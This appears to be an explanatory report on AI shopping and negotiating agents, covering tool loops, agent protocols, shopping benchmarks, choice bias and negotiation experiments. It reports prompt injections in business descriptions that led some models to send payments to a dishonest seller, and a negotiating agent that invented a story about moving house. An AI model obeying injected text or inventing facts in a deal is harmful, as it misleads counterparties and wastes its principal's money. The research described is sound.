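# AI agents that buy, negotiate, trade and handle compliance

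## How a language model comes to spend money

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calls other software and acts on the results for a person or firm, called the agent's principal. The agent spends the principal's money and takes on obligations in the principal's name. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists search, purchase, negotiation, trading and compliance among the economic actions that language models can now carry out through tools. Retailers, card networks and AI companies spent much of 2025 and 2026 building ways for agents to pay.

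A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't buy, negotiate, trade or handle compliance by itself. A chain of ordinary software connects its output to a charge on somebody's card, and how safe an agent is with money depends largely on how that software treats the output.

### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy an espresso machine for under $300 and have it delivered by Friday. The program that hosts the model, usually called the application or client, then follows these steps.

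1. The application sends the model the request, together with a list of tools. Each entry in the list has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool takes.
2. The model outputs either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured block naming one tool and giving values for its arguments. Here it might name a catalogue search, with "espresso machine" as the query and 300 as the maximum price.
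3. The application reads the block, runs the matching code and collects the output, in this case a list of machines with prices.
4. The application adds that output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model outputs another tool call or a final answer, and the loop repeats until no tool calls remain.

The developer guides of the two largest American AI companies describe the same cycle. The central point of Anthropic's *How tool use works* is that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* gives three sample tools, which fetch the weather, look up a customer's account and issue refunds for lost orders. Only the refund tool moves money, but the model receives all three in the same form, as a name with a description and some blanks to fill in.

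Because the application executes the call, a developer can add checks between steps 2 and 3 that can block it, such as a spending cap, a list of approved merchants or a request for the user's consent. A developer can also keep sensitive values from the model. OpenAI advises against making the model supply an argument that the application already has. If the order number is known, for example, the refund tool should take no arguments and the code should fill in the number. The same design suits purchases, since the model does not need to write out a card number or delivery address.

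Some tools leave the developer less room to intervene. Anthropic runs the loop for web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the work is usually complete before the developer's program receives anything. That is tolerable for a search but would be a poor arrangement for a payment.

The model has only the tool's description and the text the tool returns. If a shop labels a tool "reserve item" but the code behind it places a binding order, nothing in the model's input shows this until the result comes back, and the result may not show it either.

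### Shared connections: MCP and A2A

Early tool-using applications needed a custom connection for every service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that hosts open standards for agents, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a standard way to connect AI applications with outside systems. A shop that runs an MCP server publishes a list of tools that any compatible agent can call.

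The Model Context Protocol (2026) project released its latest specification on July 28, 2026. A tool call in this version is a short message with the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client program. Each request stands alone, so a server that needs to keep track of a shopping cart issues a reference, such as a cart number, which the model passes back in later calls. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through, the server now returns a result marked "input required", and the application collects the user's answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, which measures adoption by programmers but gives little indication of how many purchases pass through the protocol.

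MCP links an agent to tools, while the Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, links it to other agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which other agents use to find it and give it tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the first stable version appeared in March 2026 and added cryptographic signatures to the cards, so that a recipient can verify whose agent it is dealing with. The foundation took over the standard that August. In commerce, a shopper's agent and a merchant's agent can use A2A to exchange messages about products, prices and delivery. The other agent may be working for someone with opposing interests, which is rarely the case with a tool such as a database.

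### Reading and acting

Tool calls that change something in the world, such as orders, transfers, securities trades and reports filed with a regulator, are state-changing actions. A mistake in one of them does more harm than a mistake in a catalogue search, which wastes only a few seconds. Once an order goes through, money has left an account and the merchant has begun to rely on the deal, perhaps by packing the item or turning away another buyer. Undoing the order may mean paying return postage and a restocking fee. A trader who buys the wrong shares can usually only sell them again at the current price.

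MCP gives software a rough way to tell these cases apart. A server can attach four optional labels to a tool (Model Context Protocol maintainers, March 2026). They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether any change it makes is destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the same call, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. An application may skip the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If the labels are missing, the specification's default is to treat the tool as able to make destructive changes, unsafe to repeat, and able to reach outside parties.

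The label about repetition is important for shopping. If the connection drops after the application sends an order but before the reply arrives, the application cannot determine whether the order went through. Unlike repeating a search, which is harmless, repeating the order may buy a second espresso machine.

But none of the four labels concerns money. Placing an order adds a record and deletes nothing, so a developer could honestly mark an order tool "not destructive". An application that warns users only about destructive tools would then let the purchase through without a warning. Nothing enforces the labels either, so whoever runs a server can falsely mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. For this reason, the maintainers tell developers to treat labels from untrusted servers as information only and to rely on fixed controls outside the model for real guarantees.

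A product page can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, even though its principal never gave it. This is called prompt injection, and it means that a harmless search can lead to a harmful order later in the same session.

### Who knows what

The espresso purchase involves four parties, each of which lacks something that another has: the principal, the agent, the counterparty (here a merchant) and the payment provider.

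The user knows how firm the $300 limit is, what else the month's budget must cover and whether a refurbished machine would do. The agent has very little of that information, only a one-sentence instruction and the text its tools return. The merchant knows its stock, its costs and how often its courier runs late, but it sees the agent only as automated traffic, which is hard to distinguish from a program that copies prices or tests stolen cards. The payment provider sees an amount, a merchant and a payment credential but not the conversation, so it cannot tell whether the user asked for an espresso machine.

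Angie Jones of the Agentic AI Foundation describes what would close these gaps. The merchant needs to know which agent is making the request, and the payment provider needs proof that the user authorised the purchase. The agent needs a way to pay without seeing or storing the card number. All of them need a record of what the user approved and what the agent then did. Much of the engineering of 2025 and 2026, including the signed records of consent known as mandates, is meant to meet one of these needs.

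### One purchase, three questions

An agent that handles money needs capability, reliability and permission. A demonstration can show that it is able to do a task. Showing that it does the task every time takes many trials, because small failure rates compound. If an agent succeeds in nine attempts out of ten and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing eight purchases without a failure is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. An agent that finds an excellent product and pays for it without error has still done wrong if it lacked permission to buy, for example because the user wanted only a recommendation.

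The table follows the espresso purchase from search to receipt, with illustrative tool names and prices.

| Tool call | Result | Effect | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_products` | Forty listings under $300 | Reads | Capability: do the search terms bring up suitable machines? |
| `get_product` | A pump machine at $279 | Reads | Capability: is it an espresso machine, or a stovetop pot with "espresso" in its title? |
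| `get_delivery_date` | Thursday | Reads | Reliability: would the agent check the date on every run? |
| `create_cart` | $301.32 with tax | Changes the merchant's records, at no cost | Permission: does "under $300" include tax? |
| `update_cart` | Another machine, $279.72 with tax | Changes the merchant's records, at no cost | Capability: does the replacement also arrive by Friday? |
| `place_order` | Order number | Spends money | Permission: did the user approve this shop and this amount? Reliability: what happens if the reply never arrives? |
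| `get_order` | Receipt, delivery on Thursday | Reads | Reliability: does the agent's closing message match the receipt? |

An agent's permission to buy can depend on a detail that nobody thought about. In the first cart, the machine was listed at $279 but the total was not under $300, so buying it would have followed one fair reading of the instruction and broken another. The agent could avoid the problem by choosing a cheaper machine or by asking the user, though the user may have hired the agent to avoid such interruptions. Some systems show the user the final cart for approval, while others let the agent complete the order later, within limits the user set beforehand.

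Better models make agents more capable and probably more reliable. They do less to establish that an agent has permission, because part of the proof lies outside the model. Jones notes, for example, that a stronger model can't repair an unsigned payment message.

### From price-comparison programs to shopping agents

People delegated purchases to software long before language models. In the 1990s Andersen Consulting built BargainFinder, which requested a product's price from nine online music shops and compared the results. A third of the shops blocked it. Guttman, Moukas and Maes explain in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* that merchants did not want to compete on price alone, since the comparison left out whatever else they offered. An equal number of little-known shops asked to be added. A later program, Jango, got round the blocks by sending each request from the shopper's own browser,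 so it looked like an ordinary visit.

Programs of this kind compared prices and left the buying to people, but Kasbah, a marketplace from the MIT Media Laboratory, let its agents close deals. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* (Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues) describes a six-hour trial in October 1996 with 171 visitors to a symposium, who received some goods and some play money. To set up an agent, a visitor chose an item, an opening price, a limit and one of three speeds for moving from one price to the other. Agents then made one another offers, and a "yes" bound both sides. Of 625 agents, 510 made deals, though the organisers added some agents near the end to clear the remaining stock.

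Some visitors bought more than they could pay for. Each agent had its own price limit but no access to its owner's balance, so several agents could each stay within their limits and together overspend. This could also happen with real money, although play money no doubt encouraged carelessness, as some participants admitted. Chavez and colleagues proposed giving agents a shared budget. They had already simplified the agents after early tests suggested that people disliked handing a purchase to a program they could not predict. They concluded that trust would limit such agents more than AI technology would.

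Even so, the technology tightly limited what these agents could do. Kasbah traded nine kinds of goods, which users picked from a menu. BargainFinder's programmers wrote separate code for every shop, and Jango's automatic method worked on only about half of unfamiliar sites. The agents lacked software that could take a request in ordinary English and make sense of a product page it had never encountered.

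Language models supplied that. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. An agent could search, open pages, choose options and press "Buy". Their best model fully satisfied 29% of requests, against 59% for expert human shoppers and 9.6% for a simple rule that bought the first search result. They scored each purchase as follows:

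*score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)*

Suppose a user asks for a black espresso machine with a milk frother and a 15-bar pump for under $300. In WebShop, a $340 machine that meets every other requirement does not count as a success, but it still gets three of the four available points. The formula counts the budget as one more desirable feature, although for the user it is a limit on what the agent may do. This distinction did not matter in WebShop, because "Buy" only ended the episode and no money moved.

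A few months later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested a large model on the same store without training it for shopping. It gave the model one or two worked examples in which written reasoning alternated with actions and their results. A line of reasoning changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text and guides the next action. The method's success rate was ten percentage points higher than that of the specially trained systems, and commercial agents today run recognisably the same loop of thought, action and observation.

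Purchases with real money followed in 2025, when OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced a protocol for completing them inside a ChatGPT conversation. The merchant remained the legal seller, or "merchant of record", and handled payment, refunds and tax. In March 2026 OpenAI narrowed the protocol to finding products and gave merchants more room to run their own checkout. Jones takes this as evidence that new protocols have to fit the systems merchants already have. She also describes a friend who asks an agent to restock her groceries but keeps having to step in because shopping sites block automated visitors, much as the music shops blocked BargainFinder.

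## Searching for products and choosing among them

A shopping agent narrows a catalogue in stages. It turns the request into search terms, reads the listings that come back, opens a few product pages and picks one item. Each stage discards most of the remaining products, and later stages rarely recover them. If the shop's search engine matches words, a search for "espresso machine under $300" may return stovetop pots and descaling tablets along with pump machines. It may also miss a suitable machine that its seller titled "15-bar coffee maker", and comparing the other listings more carefully will not correct that.

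The agent can search again with other words, add filters or read further down the results. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions run by five language models and found that the models searched more extensively. Both people and models inspected lower-ranked listings less often, but the effect was smaller for the models. The models were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, unlike people. The order of the results therefore affects which products the agent goes on to compare.

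### Requirements missing from the request

A user who asks for an espresso machine may have a narrow counter and strongly dislike noisy pumps, but mention neither. An agent can learn this from a stored profile, if there is one, or by asking. Asking takes up the user's time, so the agent has to work out which questions are worth asking.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) contains 662 shopping tasks built around this problem, using a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products and 21.4 million reviews. For each task, the researchers fixed the right product and about ten requirements in code before having a language model write the shopper's words. The opening request contains about 60% of the requirements, some only implied. Half of the rest are in a profile that the agent must call a tool to read. The agent can learn the other half only by asking a question that contains one of several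 trigger words. It can make up to 100 tool calls and must end by recommending exactly one product.

A task counts as correct if a separate language model judges that the agent recommended the intended product or another one that meets every requirement. The table shows five of the seven models that Du and colleagues tested. The last three columns give the share of requirements that the recommended product met, split by where the agent could find each requirement.

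| Model | Tasks correct | Tasks finished | Met, from request | Met, from profile | Met, from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.1% | 84.6% | 80.6% | 72.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 99.4% | 88.1% | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.4% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 39.6% | 97.7% | 85.7% | 58.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.5% | 100.0% | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

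Claude Opus 4.6 came first even though it failed to finish about one task in seven. It was right in roughly two thirds of the tasks it finished, compared with just under half for GPT-5.4.

All seven models did worse on requirements from the profile and from answers than on those in the request. Almost every model read the profile, so the agents mostly dropped the profile requirements between reading them and choosing a product. Accuracy also fell when more requirements were implied, as when a request mentions a studio flat and leaves the agent to infer that size matters. It averaged 51.8% in tasks with at most one implied requirement and 27.2% in tasks with three or more. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect.

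GPT-5.4 asked the user questions far more often than Opus 4.6 but met only slightly more of the requirements that users revealed only when asked. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, almost immediately, while Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7 searched 15 to 17 times per task and asked in only 10–20% of tasks, usually past the halfway point. The scoring probably explains part of why asking made so little difference. An agent that finds the intended product by searching gets credit for all its requirements, including those it never learned about, and more than 95% of the correct answers were the intended product. A real user has no single intended product in the catalogue, so an agent that didn't ask would be guessing at the unstated requirements.

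Requirements that depend on other buyers' opinions, such as whether a wireless charger works with the phone standing up, had the lowest success rate of any type. The main difficulty was finding the evidence. Du and colleagues examined 104 failures in which the agent had retrieved some reviews of the product it recommended. The retrieved reviews contained text that supported the requirement in only 28 of these cases.

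### Requirements that change along the way

Shoppers also change their minds once they see what is on offer. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in whole conversations, using about 1,200 scenarios and 3.28 million products from a large online shop. A language model, Kimi K2.6, plays the customer. It follows a hidden profile and a plan for when to reveal a constraint, reject a suggestion or change the budget. A session ends when the customer reaches a workable purchase decision, gives up, or has received 30 replies from the agent. Another model, GPT-5.5, scores the individual replies and the handling of the whole session from 0 to 2, and marks each session as a success or failure. On a sample of 150 sessions, its scores matched human ones exactly in 88–97% of cases, depending on the measure.

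GPT-5 had the highest success rate among the existing systems, 71%. It averaged 1.45 points for individual replies and 1.20 for its handling of whole sessions, and every other system also scored lower on whole sessions. On average, 72% of sessions succeeded when the customer wanted one clearly described item, compared with 48% when the customer had asked for several items that belong together and the agent had to rework the set.

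The agents seem to lose requirements more by failing to track what customers have told them than by asking poor questions. In sessions that the customer abandoned, their tracking scored 0.23, compared with 0.98 in other sessions, while their questions scored 1.25, compared with 1.43. These averages alone do not prove that forgetting drove customers away, because a judge may score an agent's memory more harshly when the session ends with the customer leaving.

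Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence by changing the software around the model. Their system keeps a separate record of the customer's current requirements and rejected products, updates it during the conversation, and blocks recommendations based on outdated requirements. It also controls when the agent searches, compares or recommends, and checks product claims against the catalogue. The system raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3.5-27B from 55% to 71%, level with GPT-5. Extra training alone raised it to 65%, and training plus the system raised it to 82%, the best result on the benchmark. Removing the record of requirements from the full system cut success to 61%, a larger drop than removing any other part caused. Yang and colleagues designed the system after studying failures on this same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller with real customers.

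### Choosing from the shortlist

Once an agent has found several suitable products, it has to choose among them. WebShop and its successors score that choice against a known set of requirements, but a request as loose as "find me a good toothpaste" has no right answer to compare with. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, instead measures what sways the agent. It introduces a mock shop called ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator), which shows eight products in two rows of four. The products come from eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to buy something that would suit a typical person.

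Before each trial, the software shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings and review counts. It also added "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock badges at random.

The randomness is essential because real shops tend to put attractive products at the top. If buyers often choose the top listing, its position may have swayed them, or it may be the best product. The same problem arises with human shoppers. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) separated the two explanations using data from 166,039 Expedia search sessions, in about 30% of which hotels were ranked randomly.

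Besbes and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices from a list. It gives every product on the page a utility, a number for how attractive the product is to the agent:

*utility = row effect + column effect + badge effects + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product effect + random error*

The product effect covers everything specific to the item, such as its brand. If V is the utility without the random error, the chance that the agent picks a given product is:

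*probability = exp(V of that product) ÷ sum of exp(V) over all eight products*

The coefficients come from several thousand choices by each AI model. Because they all measure utility, they can be traded against one another. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a coefficient of 2.183 for the "Overall Pick" badge and −1.957 for the logarithm of price. The badge would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to about 50%. To see what it is worth in money, multiply the price by a factor λ, which changes utility by −1.957 × ln(λ), and find the λ that exactly cancels the badge:

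*2.183 − 1.957 × ln(λ) = 0, so λ = exp(2.183 ÷ 1.957) ≈ 3.05*

By this estimate, the agent would be as likely to buy a $30.50 tube of toothpaste with the badge as an identical $10 tube without it.

The researchers also ran the trials with two sentences added to the instructions, one telling the agent not to be influenced by position and one stating that the user was price sensitive. Gemini's badge coefficient fell to 0.285 and its price coefficient changed to −6.612. The badge then offset a price only 4% higher, or about 40 cents on the $10 tube. The table shows the same calculation for all three models in the September trials and for the advantage of the top row over the bottom row.

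| Model | Badge, default | Badge, price-sensitive user | Top row, default | Top row, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.64 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 1.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.05 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

The larger factors need some caution. About two thirds of the random price changes were between a 26% cut and a 35% rise, so applying the formula to a tripled price means extrapolating far beyond what the agents usually saw. The estimates also change over time. In the August 2025 trials, Gemini's estimated badge factor was 2.4, although the model name and instructions were the same. The badge clearly has a large effect, but its exact size is less certain.

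Giving the agent clean data instead of a web page does not remove these effects. In a second version of the experiment, the agents received a plain text list of eight products with no images. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed last. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first position, but Gemini favoured the third, so a seller can't count on one best position. The "Sponsored" label lowered a product's chances in both versions when its position stayed the same. A real advertiser usually buys a better position along with the label, so it may still gain overall.

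The models did much better on simple comparisons. When eight listings were identical except that one cost 5% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one in 37% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 1.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none. The badge and position effects appear when products differ in several ways and the agent has to weigh the differences.

### What changes with newer models

Besbes and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Brand Visibility for Agentic Commerce (BVAC)*, a marketing site's summary of the results, these models almost never failed the simple comparisons, but their favourite products differed greatly from those of earlier models. One Fitbit watch rose from about 45% of Claude Sonnet 4's choices to about 77% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but fell from 25% of GPT-4.1's choices to 6% of GPT-5.1's. The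 position GPT-4.1 had favoured most was the one GPT-5.1 favoured least. A seller could therefore lose most of its agent customers when a model is upgraded, even if its product and price stay the same.

Sellers can also adapt their listings to the agents. In the 2025 trials, Besbes and colleagues had an AI model rewrite a single product's title using only its real features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's choices by 21.8 percentage points.

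Agents seem to be less swayed by a listing's position when they reason more before choosing. Wadi and Ma varied reasoning effort and found that position affected the final choice mostly at low effort. Higher effort also reduced the disadvantage of middle listings in every model that showed one. The 2025 ACES trials left out reasoning models because they reply more slowly, so the ACES estimates may overstate the effect of position on an agent that reasons at length. However, a company that runs millions of shopping sessions has a financial reason to keep reasoning short.

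The AI newsletter Latent Space collected product recommendations from late-2026 models in 161 categories. In 28 of them, every model had the same first choice. The models disagreed about coding agents, where Anthropic's tended to recommend the company's own Claude Code and OpenAI's tended to recommend its own Codex. The survey shows that much newer models still have strong favourites, although it collected recommendations rather than purchases and did not randomise prices or positions as ACES did.

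### When the shops have agents too

In ACES the listings are fixed, and the agent can't ask the seller anything. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which each customer has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent. There are five actions: both kinds of agent send text messages and receive messages, only the customers' agents search and pay, and only the businesses' agents send order proposals. The market is for either restaurants or building contractors, and has up to 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses.

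A customer might want a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. The search results give only names and descriptions, so the agent has to message restaurants to learn about seating and prices. Bansal and colleagues measure how well it does with a simple formula:

*utility = value × fit − price paid*

Fit is 1 if the order includes every requested item and the business has every requested amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer wants outdoor seating and dishes that cost $20 on average, the value is $40. An $18 order from a restaurant with outdoor seating leaves the customer $22 better off, while a $15 order from one without it leaves the customer $15 worse off. WebShop gave partial credit for a near miss, but here a purchase that misses one requirement has no value to the customer. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains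 and losses over all completed purchases.

When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With keyword search, the commercial models did worse, but they still beat a rule that bought from the cheapest business with the right items and ignored amenities.

Agents did worse when they received more search results. As the number of results rose from three to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and some picked the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business on its list, but this did not improve its results either.

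Part of the reason may be that every model favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it in 60–100% of trials. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the most balanced model, chose the first proposal in 60% of the contractor trials and the third in 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If real agents behave this way, businesses will gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices.

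The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different orders, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. In ACES, GPT-4.1 strongly preferred some positions. The difference may arise because an ACES agent chooses straight from the list, while a Magentic agent sees the list and then talks to the businesses before paying. By then, the order of the replies may influence its choice instead of the order of the listings.

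Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, made-up customer numbers and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and the injections often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

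### Preference, quality signal or bias

An agent that responds strongly to a badge may be choosing sensibly. In a real shop, "Overall Pick" may reflect return rates or delivery records that the agent can't see, and a high position may reflect years of good sales. The agents in ACES couldn't know that a program had assigned the badges at random, and a person choosing toothpaste from a single screenshot might trust them too. The coefficient measures how much the agent relies on the signal. Whether that reliance is wise depends on how informative the signal is in the shop where the agent is buying.

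It also depends on what the user wants. The badge effect nearly vanished when the agents learned that the user was price sensitive, so by default they seem to have been guessing what a typical shopper would like, and a badge can reasonably influence that guess. The effect of position is harder to defend. The September instructions told the agents to ignore position, but that sentence alone barely changed GPT-4.1's top-row coefficient, from 1.076 to 0.977. An agent that keeps using a cue after its principal has told it not to is fairly clearly biased, even if the cue is sometimes informative.

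Another way to separate the two is to change a listing's wording but not its facts. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed agents two closely matched products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the agents chose it only half the time. That price increase measures what the sentence is worth. They ran 113,472 trials, mostly on older models such as GPT-4o. One pair of sentences told the agent either that nine out of ten buyers keep the product or that one in ten returns it. These state the same fact, yet agents accepted one of the largest price increases in the study for the first version, which no theory of quality signals can justify. By contrast, a claim that 10,000 customers chose the product would justify some increase if it were true.

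Their method also shows a weakness of simply counting choices. Six of the sentences looked equally powerful because each won at least 95% of trials when prices were equal, but their worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Even the largest of these effects is much smaller than the tripling that ACES implies for Gemini's badge. The settings differ a good deal, however, because Buecheler and colleagues tested a seller's own sentence on two nearly identical products, where a price gap is hard to miss, while ACES tested a badge from the shop itself among eight different products.

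Taking the first acceptable proposal can also make sense, because waiting takes time and later offers may be no better. People often shop this way. But it isn't justified when prices vary and the agent has been told to find the lowest price that meets every requirement, as in Magentic Marketplace, since a software agent can compare three proposals with very little effort.

None of these experiments asked a person whether they were happy with the purchase. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 human participants. Participants were much more likely to choose randomly sponsored e-books with a persuasive chatbot than with ordinary search placement. But when they could then keep the book or take a dollar, the share who kept the book did not drop significantly. Measuring whether a purchase left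 buyers worse off requires evidence about the buyers, not only evidence that they were steered.

An agent's default preference can be harmless for one shopper and still matter for the market. If 77% of people who ask an agent for a fitness watch get the same one, many of them would be better served by another because of their wrist size, phone or budget. Human shoppers make different mistakes from one another, so some of their errors cancel out across the market. Copies of the same AI model tend to repeat the same mistake until the user states a preference or the developer changes the model.

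## Negotiating prices and contracts

Finding the right product is most of an agent's job when prices are fixed, but if they are negotiable, the agent can still give away most of what the deal is worth. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 used a few ideas from the economics of bargaining to measure how much agents give away and to whom.

### What a deal is worth

Suppose a seller has a coffee grinder that cost her $40, and a buyer would get $70 worth of use from it. These amounts are their reservation prices, the lowest price she can accept and the highest he can pay without ending up worse off than with no deal. The $30 difference is the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $5, while at $50, she gains $10 and he gains $20.

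At $75, the buyer loses $5 and would be better off walking away. Economists call such a contract individually irrational, because one party would refuse it after a correct calculation. The buyer and seller still have a combined gain of $30, so the deal would count as a success in an experiment that measured only completed deals or total surplus.

Delay reduces each side's gain from a deal. A common way to model this is to multiply each side's gain by its own discount factor once for every round of offers after the first. If both factors are 0.9 and the two sides settle on $65 in the third round, the seller's $25 gain is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $25 = $20.25 and the buyer's $5 gain is worth $4.05.

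Impatience also weakens a bargainer. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two rational, fully informed people would split a surplus if they took turns making offers. Whoever proposes offers the other side exactly what it could get by waiting a round. Let δB and δS be the buyer's and seller's discount factors, x the share the buyer keeps when proposing, and y the share the seller keeps when proposing. Then:

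*1 − x = δS × y and 1 − y = δB × x, so x = (1 − δS) ÷ (1 − δB × δS)*

If both factors are 0.9 and the buyer proposes first, he keeps about 53% of the surplus and pays $54.21. If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is still 0.9, he keeps 16% and pays $65.31. So a price of $65 may mean that the buyer's agent bargained badly, or only that the buyer was in a hurry.

### A market with agents on both sides

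Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents traded goods that people owned. Claude interviewed 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each, asking what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the company's messaging system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

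Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which only after they had answered a survey. Agents in that market made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings. The participants later met to hand over the goods.

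Because the same items were on offer in every market, the researchers could compare what one item fetched with different agents. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. To average over such cases, they fitted this equation to all 782 deals in the four markets:

*price = item effect + market effect + a × (1 if the seller has Opus) + b × (1 if the buyer has Opus) + random error*

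The item effect accounts for price differences between items, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, so *a* and *b* measure the effect of the agents. The table gives these two estimates and others from the study. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
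| Opus instead of Haiku: deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Opus instead of Haiku: satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |
| Aggressive instructions: price paid as buyer | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

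The gaps of roughly $2.50 are substantial relative to the median price of $12. They may be somewhat overestimated, because Opus agents may also have been better at finding promising trades.

Participants barely noticed the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could be due to chance. Anthropic warns that people with weaker agents might not realise they are losing out. But both mixed markets were simulations, and someone who had actually sold a bike for $38 might have judged the price more critically.

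Some participants told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gap shrank to about $1 and could have been due to chance. For buyers, the p-value implies a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so hard bargaining could have saved them $3 an item, more than using Opus did. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the choice of model matters more than the instructions.

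A much larger competition suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. Researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins had entrants write instructions for negotiating agents, which then met in more than 180,000 negotiations. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reports that warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, partly because opponents kept walking away from an agent built only to win. "Negotiate hard" may therefore be a poor instruction. One of the best performers, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport first and then used what it had learned to claim more of the surplus.

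The volunteers in the Project Deal pilot worked for the company that made the agents, traded with colleagues and got their spending money from the organisers, so few had reason to exploit anyone. The number of completed deals is also a poor measure of their value, since one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another agent made up a story about moving house while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog. In a sale between strangers, an invented detail like that could amount to misrepresentation.

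### A bargaining problem with a known solution

Project Deal could compare one agent with another, but nobody knew the participants' true reservation prices, so nobody could calculate how much surplus the agents had missed. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a supply-chain problem for which economists have worked out how rational players would behave. A seller makes a product at a cost of $30 a unit, and a buyer orders stock from the seller and resells it at $60 a unit. Demand averages either 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two agents alternate offers for up to ten rounds. Each offer names a quantity and a total payment, and their profits are:

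*buyer's expected profit = 60 × expected sales − payment*

*seller's profit = payment − 30 × quantity*

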